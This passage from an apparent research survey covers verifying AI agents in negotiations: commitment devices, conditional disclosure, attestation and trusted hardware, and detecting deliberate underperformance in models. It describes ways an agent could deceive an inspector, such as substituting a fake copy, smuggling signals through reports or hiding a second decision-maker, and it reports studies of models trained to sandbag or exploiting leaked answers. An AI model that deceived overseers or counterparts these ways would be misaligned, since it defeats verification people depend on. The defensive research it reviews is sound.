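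### Disclosure to an agent that has bound itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*, under which B would admit the inspectors only if A had committed to give a strong B 60 and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 60 instead of 50, and A gets 40 instead of the 30 it would get from fighting.

The idea builds on earlier work about promises that depend on other promises. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in two-player games without private information, any outcome the players could bring about is an equilibrium of a suitable commitment game, provided the outcome gives each player at least what it can secure alone. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends it to players with private information, but only for outcomes that are *incentive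 compatible*, meaning that they give no player a reason to lie about its type.

Incentive compatibility, the requirement that B can't gain by misreporting its type, rules out the deal that DiGiovanni and Clifton want. That deal gives B 60 if it has a 60% chance of winning and 30 if it has a 30% chance. If B could only report its type, a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 60. If disclosure is verifiable, a weak B can either show that it is weak and get 30, or refuse and face a fight worth 20 to it. It therefore discloses, and DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop incentive compatibility. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that no procedure completes every worthwhile trade relied on the same requirement. With conditional disclosure, a seller who values an item at 0.30 and a buyer who values it at 0.50 could trade at 0.40.

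In the formal model, each player submits a *device* that reads the other players' devices and then decides what to disclose and what to do. Devices could easily go in circles, with each waiting to see whether the other will disclose. To avoid this, the devices in the theorem check only whether the others are the agreed devices. Each one follows two rules:

- Disclose your type to every player whose device is the agreed one, and to nobody else.
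- If every device is the agreed one, carry out your part of the deal. Otherwise, punish the player who departed from it.

The theorem covers every outcome that is *feasible*, meaning that some joint plan produces it, and *interim individually rational*. The second condition sets a floor under what each type of each player receives. For player *j* of type *t*<sub>j</sub>, the outcome *x*<sub>j</sub> must satisfy

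*x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> E[*u*<sub>j</sub>(*t*, *a*, *τ*)]

The right-hand side is what *j* can expect from its best action *a* when the others use their harshest joint punishment *τ*. The expectation is over the other players' types *t*, which *j* doesn't know. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium outcomes of the commitment game are exactly those that meet both conditions. These include outcomes that waste nothing, as long as they meet the floor.

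In their proof, DiGiovanni and Clifton first check that every device has the information it needs. If all the devices match, all the players disclose their types, so they can carry out a deal that depends on those types. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other and can coordinate the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton then check that no player gains by submitting a different device. A player who does so gets at most its punishment payoff, and the deal gives it at least that much.

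The punishment works only if the punishers keep their secrets from the player they are punishing. An earlier proposal by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes supports fewer outcomes because its devices disclose secrets to everyone, including that player. In the example, B would reveal its weak point even to an A that had promised nothing.

Punishment also lets the theorem support deals that one side would dislike. If B fights whatever A offers, A expects only 48. The equal split gives A 58, so it qualifies, even though A averages 60 when there are no devices. A would accept it under threat of a fight. The threat is believable only because B's device binds B to carry it out, even though fighting would leave a weak B 10 worse off than taking the deal.

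The theorem also doesn't determine which deal in the range of 50 to 70 is reached with a strong B. If A's device requires 55 and B's requires 65, the devices don't match and each punishes the other. Two developers who build their agents separately could therefore cause a fight even if both agents have excellent commitment devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest agreeing on targets in advance or building devices that accept several. They also doubt that separately trained neural networks could interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

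### Programs that check behaviour

The theorem's devices accept only an exact match, so they are as fragile as the identical-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program, *ϵGroundedFairSIRBot*, that responds to other programs based on their behaviour. It extends a simpler program by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice.

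The new program simulates the other program to decide how to act and whether to disclose its type. When choosing an action, it first checks whether the other program would disclose its own type, and punishes it if not. If the other program would disclose, the new program cooperates only if the other would also keep its side of the deal. It discloses its own type if the other program would both disclose and cooperate. When there are more than two players, it also discloses to those who are helping to punish a cheat.

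Each program runs the other, which runs the first in turn, so the process needs a way to stop. At every level of simulation, the programs use a shared random draw and, with probability ε, disclose or cooperate without checking. All copies use the same draw, so they stop together. The programs can't detect which level they are on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real deal.

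These unchecked steps give a cheat a small opening. Its average gain is at most

δ = *u* · ((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1)

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *u* is 100, the limit is about 11 when ε is 5% and about 2 when ε is 1%. But a smaller ε makes the process longer. It is sure to end after two stopping draws in a row, which take about 400 levels on average at 5% and about 10,000 at 1%, and the number of simulations can grow exponentially with depth. The result shows that conditional disclosure doesn't depend on identical code, but the program is a long way from something two large models could run. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to build it with neural networks. They suggest replacing the hard-coded decisions with learned ones, as a 2021 study by Adrian Hutter did for programs of the simpler kind.

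### What has to hold outside the model

The theorem assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities for each type. If they don't, they may disagree about whether a deal is worth signing. A prefers the equal split to its best offer without inspection only if it puts the probability of a strong B between 1/2 and 2/3, but it prefers giving B 60 if B proves it is strong and 20 otherwise at any probability up to 3/4. If developers don't know what their opponents believe, they should choose terms like the second, which are acceptable under a wide range of beliefs.

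An agent that doesn't reason with probabilities may be open to manipulation by true statements. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a player that judges each move by the worst result that could follow. In one small game, this player would move right, giving its opponent a payoff of 2. The opponent then truthfully commits to a particular reply if the player moves left. This rules out the worst result of moving left, so the player moves left and the opponent gets 3. The opponent discloses this part of its plans because it expects to profit from the player's reaction.

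The theorem assumes that B can't fake its disclosure. This assumption is hard to satisfy with software, because B has to show that the code it shared is the code that will run.

Commitments must also be binding before the systems share any facts. If A can withdraw after the inspection, it will offer a strong B 50 instead of the promised 60 and attack B's weak point. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) examines a weaker arrangement in which players talk first and can still reject the contract afterwards. That may suit agents that share only harmless facts, but it doesn't protect B's weak point.

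An outside system could enforce commitments without either agent reading the other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. It proposes a scheme in which each agent announces its planned action, sees the others' plans, and then votes on whether to commit. If all vote yes, the environment holds them to their plans. Under this scheme, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes an equilibrium. But the scheme deals only with commitment, so A would still not know whether B was strong and would have the same reason to gamble.

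The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that A's knowledge does no harm later. In the model, the game ends when the players have acted, but in practice A still knows where B's weak point is, and a promise about this dispute doesn't cover the next one. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) observe in *NDAI Agreements* that Pythagoras could not have explained his theorem and then made his listeners forget it if they didn't pay. When the listener is software, its owner can delete the copy that learned the secret.

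### Copies that report only the deal

DiGiovanni and Clifton would confine the inspecting copies to a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what the two commitment devices require and report only the resulting actions and any facts the devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't regard the box as a mediator because it makes no decisions about the bargain, but both sides have to trust whoever built it.

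Stephenson and colleagues describe how such a box could work with existing hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the computer's owner. They apply it to the sale of an invention. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. The inventor doesn't explain it to the investor, who could then copy it without paying. Inside the sealed environment, the inventor's agent can explain everything to the investor's agent. If the agents agree on a deal, the environment releases the invention and the payment; otherwise, it deletes the session. An equal split of the extra 60 gives the inventor 70 and the investor 30.

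Real hardware has flaws, and Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret it can protect. They divide the secret among several hardware providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance of detecting a breach by any one provider and *C* is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

Φ = *k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

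With three providers and a penalty of 10, the limit is 210 if the chance of detection is 50%, but only about 11 if it is 10%. The approach suits commercial secrets better than military ones, because no penalty on a chip maker is likely to match the value of a weakness that would decide a war.

The box also has to prevent an honest-looking report from carrying hidden information. B's weak point is in one of two places, so a single yes-or-no signal can reveal it. A's copy could propose 60 for B if the weak point is in the first place and 61 if it is in the second. Deleting the copy afterwards would not help. To prevent this, A and B could agree on a fixed set of possible reports before the copies go in, such as "60" and "30", and use a rule that both have checked to choose between them. They would also need to fix the time of the report, since a delay can carry a signal. Even then, no box can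 hide a fact that the deal depends on, so A would learn from a report of 60 that B is strong.

Another option is to build agents in separate modules, so that B can show the code that governs its strategy while keeping its private facts in another module. *Secure computation*, in which parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, might replace the sealed hardware. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention both possibilities but have not built either.

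A secure environment is of little use if the agents inside it don't respond to its protection. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's agent, in 2,000 runs across ten inventions. Another model scored how much of the invention the answer gave away, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary setting and 0.45 when the agent was told that the conversation was inside a trusted execution environment. In some runs, the agent could also check an *attestation*, signed evidence from hardware about what software it is running. A successful check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

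All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's barely changed, and GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The checks were simulated, and low disclosure might reflect a cautious negotiating style rather than doubt about security. But an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park had a similar result. Language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under this kind of protection.

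The response to the bare claim is the more dangerous failure for B. The models shared about 50% more because of a sentence in the prompt, and a dishonest opponent could show B the same sentence in a room that records everything.

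## Checking that the inspected model is the one that will act

B can deceive A about which model A is inspecting, just as a dishonest host can deceive B about the room where the inspection takes place. Suppose a weak B hands over a copy of a strong agent instead of itself. A reads the copy correctly, offers 50 instead of 20, and B gains 30. If A has agreed to pay 60 for proof of strength, B gains 40.

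Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe a hopeful case in which AIs let their counterparts examine copies of them until satisfied. Soon after it appeared, a reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. The reply conceded that optimists can overstate their case by passing over the practical problems, and that research on programs that read each other had not really discussed how one agent gets evidence that it holds the other's actual code. Very capable AIs might solve this in ways people can't foresee, but they might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. Another reader added that even full access to the device the other AI is communicating from would not be enough, because that device could hold a modified copy while the original runs elsewhere or waits offline for a set date.

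### What has to match

Suppose two robots play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons, after each has read the other's program. Both programs may output "cooperate", but the text of a program doesn't guarantee that the robot's arm will press the matching button. This gap between code and action is one of five places where a genuine reading can mislead an agent like B.

| What A must tie to its reading | How a genuine reading could still mislead A |
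|---|---|
| Weights | A reads one model and B bargains with another |
| Context and tools | The weights match, but the inspected prompt set B's limit at 50 and the live one sets it at 20 |
| Hardware | The inspected machine runs the approved agent, while a second machine makes B's decisions |
| Action | The approved agent accepts 50 and B's forces attack anyway |
| Updates and successors | B retrains the agent after the inspection, or replaces it |

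An agent that runs on rented computers depends on its main weights, its context, adapters (small sets of extra weights), tools and other agents, as Bodea, Misono and colleagues explain in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025). Different organisations often control these parts.

Mismatches also happen without dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that offered the open model Kimi K2 to customers. At some of them, the model's use of tools was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks kept the company's service from choosing the most likely words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Settings change too. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents a flagship model whose maximum context grew between its preview and its full release, from 1,048,576 to 1,310,720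 *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### A published hash of the weights

The easiest check uses a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. B can publish the hash of its weights before talks begin without revealing the weights. If A later receives the file, it can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to see whether B has swapped the file since.

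Software for this already exists. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In the format published by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, a single digital signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, including its weights and configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its public catalogue this way. A has to trust the hashing method and trust the publisher to protect its signing key. The process takes little more work than reading the files once.

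A hash commits B to a file but not to using it. B could publish the hash of a strong model, hand over that model for inspection, and use a different one to bargain. Hashes also can't show how similar two models are, since even a tiny update produces a completely different hash. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it. They suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one in only a few known ways. Such records would still depend on the security of the computers that produce them.

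### Attestation by secure hardware

To check that the running program matches the file, A needs evidence from the machine. When a machine with a secure chip starts up, it hashes each layer of software before running it and stores the hashes, called *measurements*, in a protected register. A then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements, using a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.

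A makes three checks on the signed report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurements must match a reference that A trusts, and the random number must be the one A has just sent, which stops B from presenting an old report. Scher and Thiergart propose that the chip hash and sign the weights and code once when inspectors examine the model and again when it is deployed, so that an outsider can compare the two hashes.

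The measurements can cover more than weights. Bodea and colleagues' Omega system combines hashes of an agent's model, adapters, prompts and tools into one attested identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that if an agent's full set of tools is known in advance, an attestation could also guarantee that the agent has no others during that session. This matters for A because a negotiator's limit is usually in its prompt. But a matching hash shows only that the prompt hasn't changed. A must also have read the prompt or have other evidence of its contents, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

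Approved software can still let another model make the decisions. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that attestation covers the initial software and configuration, but does not by itself restrict what the software sends over a network. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant in a secure environment and confirms that its software is correct. The assistant's reasoning, however, comes from Claude, which runs outside the secure environment and is contacted over the internet. B could deceive A in the same way, with an attested program that only asks another model whether to accept each offer. A therefore has to study what the approved code does as well as confirm that it is running.

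A also has to trust the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) states that the service provider must guarantee that the key at the root of the system hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. With a stolen key, B could sign a false report. B may also own the building where the chips are, and most of this hardware isn't designed to resist its owner. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the trend has been towards low running costs, even where this means giving up resistance to physical attack. Bodea and colleagues say Omega isn't meant to defend against physical attacks or *side channels*, which are leaks through things like timing. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't easily audit the hardware.

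Secure mode can now run with little loss of performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced the output of NVIDIA's H100 chips by 4–8%. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% with a well-configured system, 30–40% with some standard software, and 10–13% when training a model on eight chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but each of their comparisons used the same machine with secure mode on and off. They did not test whether the protection works or how long attestation takes. They also ran secure mode on up to eight chips at once, whereas Scher and Thiergart reported in 2024 that it worked with only one H100.

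### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

A can avoid relying on B's hardware by keeping the copy it inspected and checking whether that copy would have produced the messages B sends. But identical copies of a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different outputs.

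Their method, Token-DiFR, removes most of the legitimate reasons for two copies to differ. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If A and B agree on the seed, both can compute the same score for every possible token *i*:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T* · *g*<sub>i</sub>

Here *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for the token, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the random number the seed assigns to it, and *T* sets how much chance matters. The model outputs the token with the highest total. A then uses its copy to compute the highest total and subtracts the total of the token B sent. If B sent "refuse" with a total of 3.1 and A's copy gives "accept" a total of 5.2, the gap is 2.1, which is probably too large to be caused by rounding. A averages such gaps over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

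In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the real model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. For one of the models, small changes in *T* were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip.

Comparing activations is faster and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression, but it doesn't show that the model chose the words. B could produce the sentence "I refuse anything below 50" some other way, run it through the approved model, and send A the resulting activations, which would match perfectly. A can use a shared seed to check the choice of words as well.

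Exact agreement is possible if B records enough detail. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran common model-serving software repeatedly, keeping the chip type, software versions, weights and number of simultaneous requests the same, and got results identical to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also used a program on an ordinary processor to predict the results of several NVIDIA chips. B would have to record only one extra whole number for each step of the computation, and A's check would become pass or fail. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary where providers use many different systems, but two parties negotiating an inspection could agree on a single system.

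These checks add almost no work for B. A must recompute what it checks, although processing a finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating it. The bigger drawback is disclosure, since A needs B's weights and the full prompt. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to limit disclosure in which B sends hashes of the model's intermediate results as it works, A picks a few stages to check, and secure hardware recomputes only those. This again requires trusting the hardware, but only for the check.

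If A can't see B's weights or control B's seed, it has to judge B by its behaviour. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, show that this is error-prone. They tested six existing methods on an honest service running the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, and every method wrongly rejected it in at least one. Three methods rejected the service every time it switched off the model's reasoning mode. Three legitimate configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three sets of altered weights did, so a tolerance wide enough to accept the honest service would also accept the altered models. More evidence made false rejections more common, because it made the harmless differences clearer.

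Lu and colleagues address this by listing the permitted configurations in advance and accepting the service only if a single one of them explains all the evidence. This method separated honest services from substitutes far better than existing methods did. But they treat instructions added by the provider as potentially legitimate, and in a negotiation those instructions may set B's limit. A and B would therefore need to agree on both the model and the exact prompts B may use.

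### Physical and third-party inspection

These checks cover only the computation that B declares. To find out whether B is using other machines, someone has to inspect the site. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic. An inspector can later demand the data behind any hash, and B sends that data to a secure facility for checking. Passive splitters in the optical cables let B confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The scheme assumes that someone is guarding the building against hidden connections. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

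If B misreports a fraction *p* of its records and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects one record in a thousand. That suits a treaty against large secret projects. But in a negotiation, B might need to cheat in only one message. If that message is one of 10,000, the same number of checks would find it only about 27% of the time. A should therefore always check the message that settles the deal before the deal takes effect.

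Electrical measurements can help without exposing the contents of the computation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a detector compared a chip's current draw with the patterns of declared work and flagged every type of hidden training in the test. It couldn't distinguish hidden training from other undeclared work, including work unrelated to AI. The detector also needs genuine examples of the declared work. The study compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is authentic, so A faces the true-copy problem again.

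Human inspectors require less new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors watch tests of a model alongside its developers, but the inspectors would see sensitive material and might still struggle to confirm which code was running. The two sides could also use a data centre they both trust, although B could bring the wrong model there too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six sources of evidence, all of which a cheat would have to defeat: features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

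Most of the technical parts are not ready for use between hostile states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed. One estimate Ansari cites is that development would take 18 months to four years, and installing enough of the new chips would take another four years. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible. This lower standard would help A only if A learned of the tampering early enough to change its offer or impose a penalty.

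### From approved code to action

The robots' problem remains even if A knows exactly what program B is running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment that tied a recorded outcome to the state of the machine. A chip signed a hash of the outcome together with a fresh random number, so nobody could substitute a different outcome and keep a valid signature. The experiment used stand-ins for the model and its decision.

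A valid signature shows that the outcome came from an approved machine, but not that the model would give the same answer every time. If B's model accepts an offer nine times out of ten, B could run it repeatedly until it refuses, then submit the signed refusal. Fixing the seed before the offer arrives, as in Token-DiFR, would prevent this as long as B can't change the input either.

A and B can ensure that the inspected model is the one that acts when the action happens entirely in software. Suppose a contract takes effect only when it is signed with a particular digital key, and that key exists only inside the attested environment. Then only the approved program can accept a deal. A promise not to attack is harder to secure this way, because B's forces could attack without using the key. A would know what B's negotiator had agreed to but would still need some other reason to expect B to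 comply, such as a penalty for breaking the agreement.

### Changes made after the inspection

A reading can also go out of date. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions and refuses to run the agent if any differ. It checks only once, when a request first enters the system. Bodea and colleagues likewise assume that a component stays as it was when Omega validated it. An operator might also restore an old but valid record, a risk that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* calls rollback.

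One answer is to repeat the check at the moment of decision. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each attestation applies to one requested action and has an expiry time, so an agent can't reuse it for another action or use it after it expires. A could likewise require a new attestation with B's final acceptance instead of relying on one from the start of the talks. B's context grows with every message, so the two sides need rules about which changes are allowed, such as new messages from A but no new instructions from B's owner. These rules are easier to enforce if B delegates the talks to a separate, simpler program.

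Successors are harder to control, because B could leave the approved agent untouched and transfer its powers to a new one. Every attestation of the old agent would still be accurate. A lasting agreement must therefore bind whoever controls B's resources, or require each successor to pass the same inspection before it takes over.

### Can one AI ever know what another is running?

In an online debate about whether AIs could see each other's source code, one participant could easily imagine them exchanging files but couldn't see how either would prove which file it was running, let alone which it would run tomorrow. Another replied that the code a machine is running is an ordinary fact about the world, which an AI can learn by observation and inference. It might attach instruments to the other machine's processor, copy its memory and work out the program from what it finds. The second participant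 still considered the general problem hard and unsolved.

Sceptics answered that the more an agent could gain by deceiving the other, the more reason the other has to doubt what it is shown. A more practical suggestion was for each agent to keep detailed logs, which the other could compare with the declared code and the agent's visible behaviour. The comparison could provide good evidence that the declared program is running, but not that it is the only program running.

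To rule out a second program, A has to know how much computing power B has. One participant proposed making B work on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, until it had no capacity left to run anything in secret. Another objected that B could understate the speed of its machines or solve the puzzles with a faster method that A doesn't know about.

Work on verifying AI agreements uses a similar idea called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the computation they have confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. Scher and Thiergart note that the declared total can fall well short of the real one because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Measurements of power use can reduce this uncertainty, especially if the inspectors can rerun the declared work.

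This research supports the view that the question is empirical and that the answer depends on how much of B's hardware A can observe. A could become confident about a known data centre with guarded doors and monitored cables. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and until A has done it, B's real decision-maker could be running in one that A doesn't know about.

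## Estimating what the other model can do

Once A knows it is inspecting the right model, it has to work out how strong B is. In the worked example, this means telling a 60% chance of winning a fight from a 30% chance. A general test score isn't enough for that, because A needs to know how well B would perform the contested task with the tools, computing power and helpers it will really have.

### The model is only part of the opponent

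The same model can perform very differently depending on its working conditions. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) had AI agents teach skills to small language models by editing their weights directly. On four of these skills, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 37 out of 100 when it had to design each edit by reasoning and could run the small model at most 10 times. It averaged 72 when it could try out edits, keep the best and use 50 runs. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 15 to 69. Each average covers only four attempts, but the gaps are large.

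If A tests B's model in a plain chat window, it may mistake a strong B for a weak one. B's odds also depend on how many copies it can run at once, and on assets such as money or weapons that examining a model would not reveal. Attested lists of tools and counts of B's chips can provide some of the missing information. Because the odds also depend on A's strength, A should attempt the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the results.

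### Why success tells A more than failure

If B completes a difficult task while A watches, B can do that task. If B fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked a tool or a hint, or failed on purpose. Testing helps A against the usual bluff, in which a weak B claims to be strong, because B would have to complete the task.

A still has to make sure B can't reach the answers another way. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks to analyse or change. In early versions of a few tasks, Astra worked out hidden answers from traces left in the files. Astra passed one of these tasks four times out of five before the researchers rebuilt it, and zero times out of five afterward.

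The same study shows that a model can fail a task it could do with better instructions. In one task, Astra had to rewrite a classifier of cat and dog breeds so that it treated pairs of similar breeds as single classes. Astra failed on all ten networks, but passed on eight of them after the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that certain numbers inside the network are never negative. This is an example of *elicitation*, which means prompting or training a model so that it shows its full ability.

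A strong B usually benefits when A recognises its strength, but it may sometimes do better by looking weak. If A mistakes it for a weak B and offers 20, B fights and gets 50, which is no better than before. But if A has also neglected its defences, raising B's chance of winning to 70%, B gets 60.

Suppose A starts with a 40% estimate that B is strong. A strong B would always hide its strength, and A's tests would expose it half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, A should lower its estimate only to 25%. If the tests would expose hidden strength 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 6%. Even then, no finite set of tests can rule out behaviour that appears only on untested inputs.

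Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is also hard to define in practice because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it is a shortfall from an ability that the tester may not know. The study compares a model's answers to plain questions with its answers when a note warns that high scorers will lose some of their abilities. If the model does its best on the plain questions, a lower score with the warning is suspicious even when nobody knows the model's true ability.

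### Inspectors against underperforming models

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners used a contest between two teams to test how well inspectors can catch underperformance (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The first team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm the hidden ability. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

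The second team had to identify the underperformers. It could compare each model only with a small one that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models. An assessment counted as correct if the team put the chance of underperformance at 90% or more for an underperformer, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

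| Model | What it was | Inspectors' estimate before training it | After they could train models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

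The inspectors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. The scoring rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence. Still, after the first phase they declared Cedar the only model fit for release. They had also treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as deliberate, because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

### Questions and answers only

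In the first phase, the inspectors mainly gave each model different instructions and looked for surprising jumps in its score. Honest models often improved as much as Cedar, sometimes after instructions unrelated to the task.

Asking a model directly whether it is underperforming doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about underperformance. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six.

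Neuropsychologists test for faked impairment by looking for scores below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers.

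A preference for certain answer positions can be a clue that a model is underperforming on purpose. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time when instructed to underperform. An inspector could look for such a pattern even when the score seems plausible.

Tasks that produce something checkable, such as code, may give more reliable estimates of ability than multiple-choice questions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models writing code sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would underperform, then wrote correct code anyway. However, those models were responding to cues in the prompt, whereas Oak was trained to underperform and did so on practical hacking challenges with tools.

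An inspector can also read a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR, which evaluates AI models, conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. A would have less reason to trust answers from a rival's developer, and a model trained like Cedar may never mention underperforming in its reasoning.

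### Access to activations

With access to activations, A can use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a particular pattern in them. Taylor and colleagues' inspectors told each model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, then trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. When they applied the probes to the models' test answers, Cedar stood out clearly on many tasks. This was probably the inspectors' best evidence in the first phase, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it.

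They had some reason for caution, because harmless double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and the probe for Oak's final layer failed its validation check. Research reviewed in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also finds that probes vary in accuracy from model to model and perform poorly on kinds of deception they were not built for.

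Activations might also help A estimate B's ability directly. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate a model's performance from its internal representations. But such a predictor has to learn from measured scores, so if B underperformed while A was collecting them, it would learn to predict the lower scores.

### Weights and the right to train

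The inspectors got their best results from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. For each test, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one example of a stronger model solving a task, then reran the whole test. Cedar then scored higher than it did when given its password. The inspectors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

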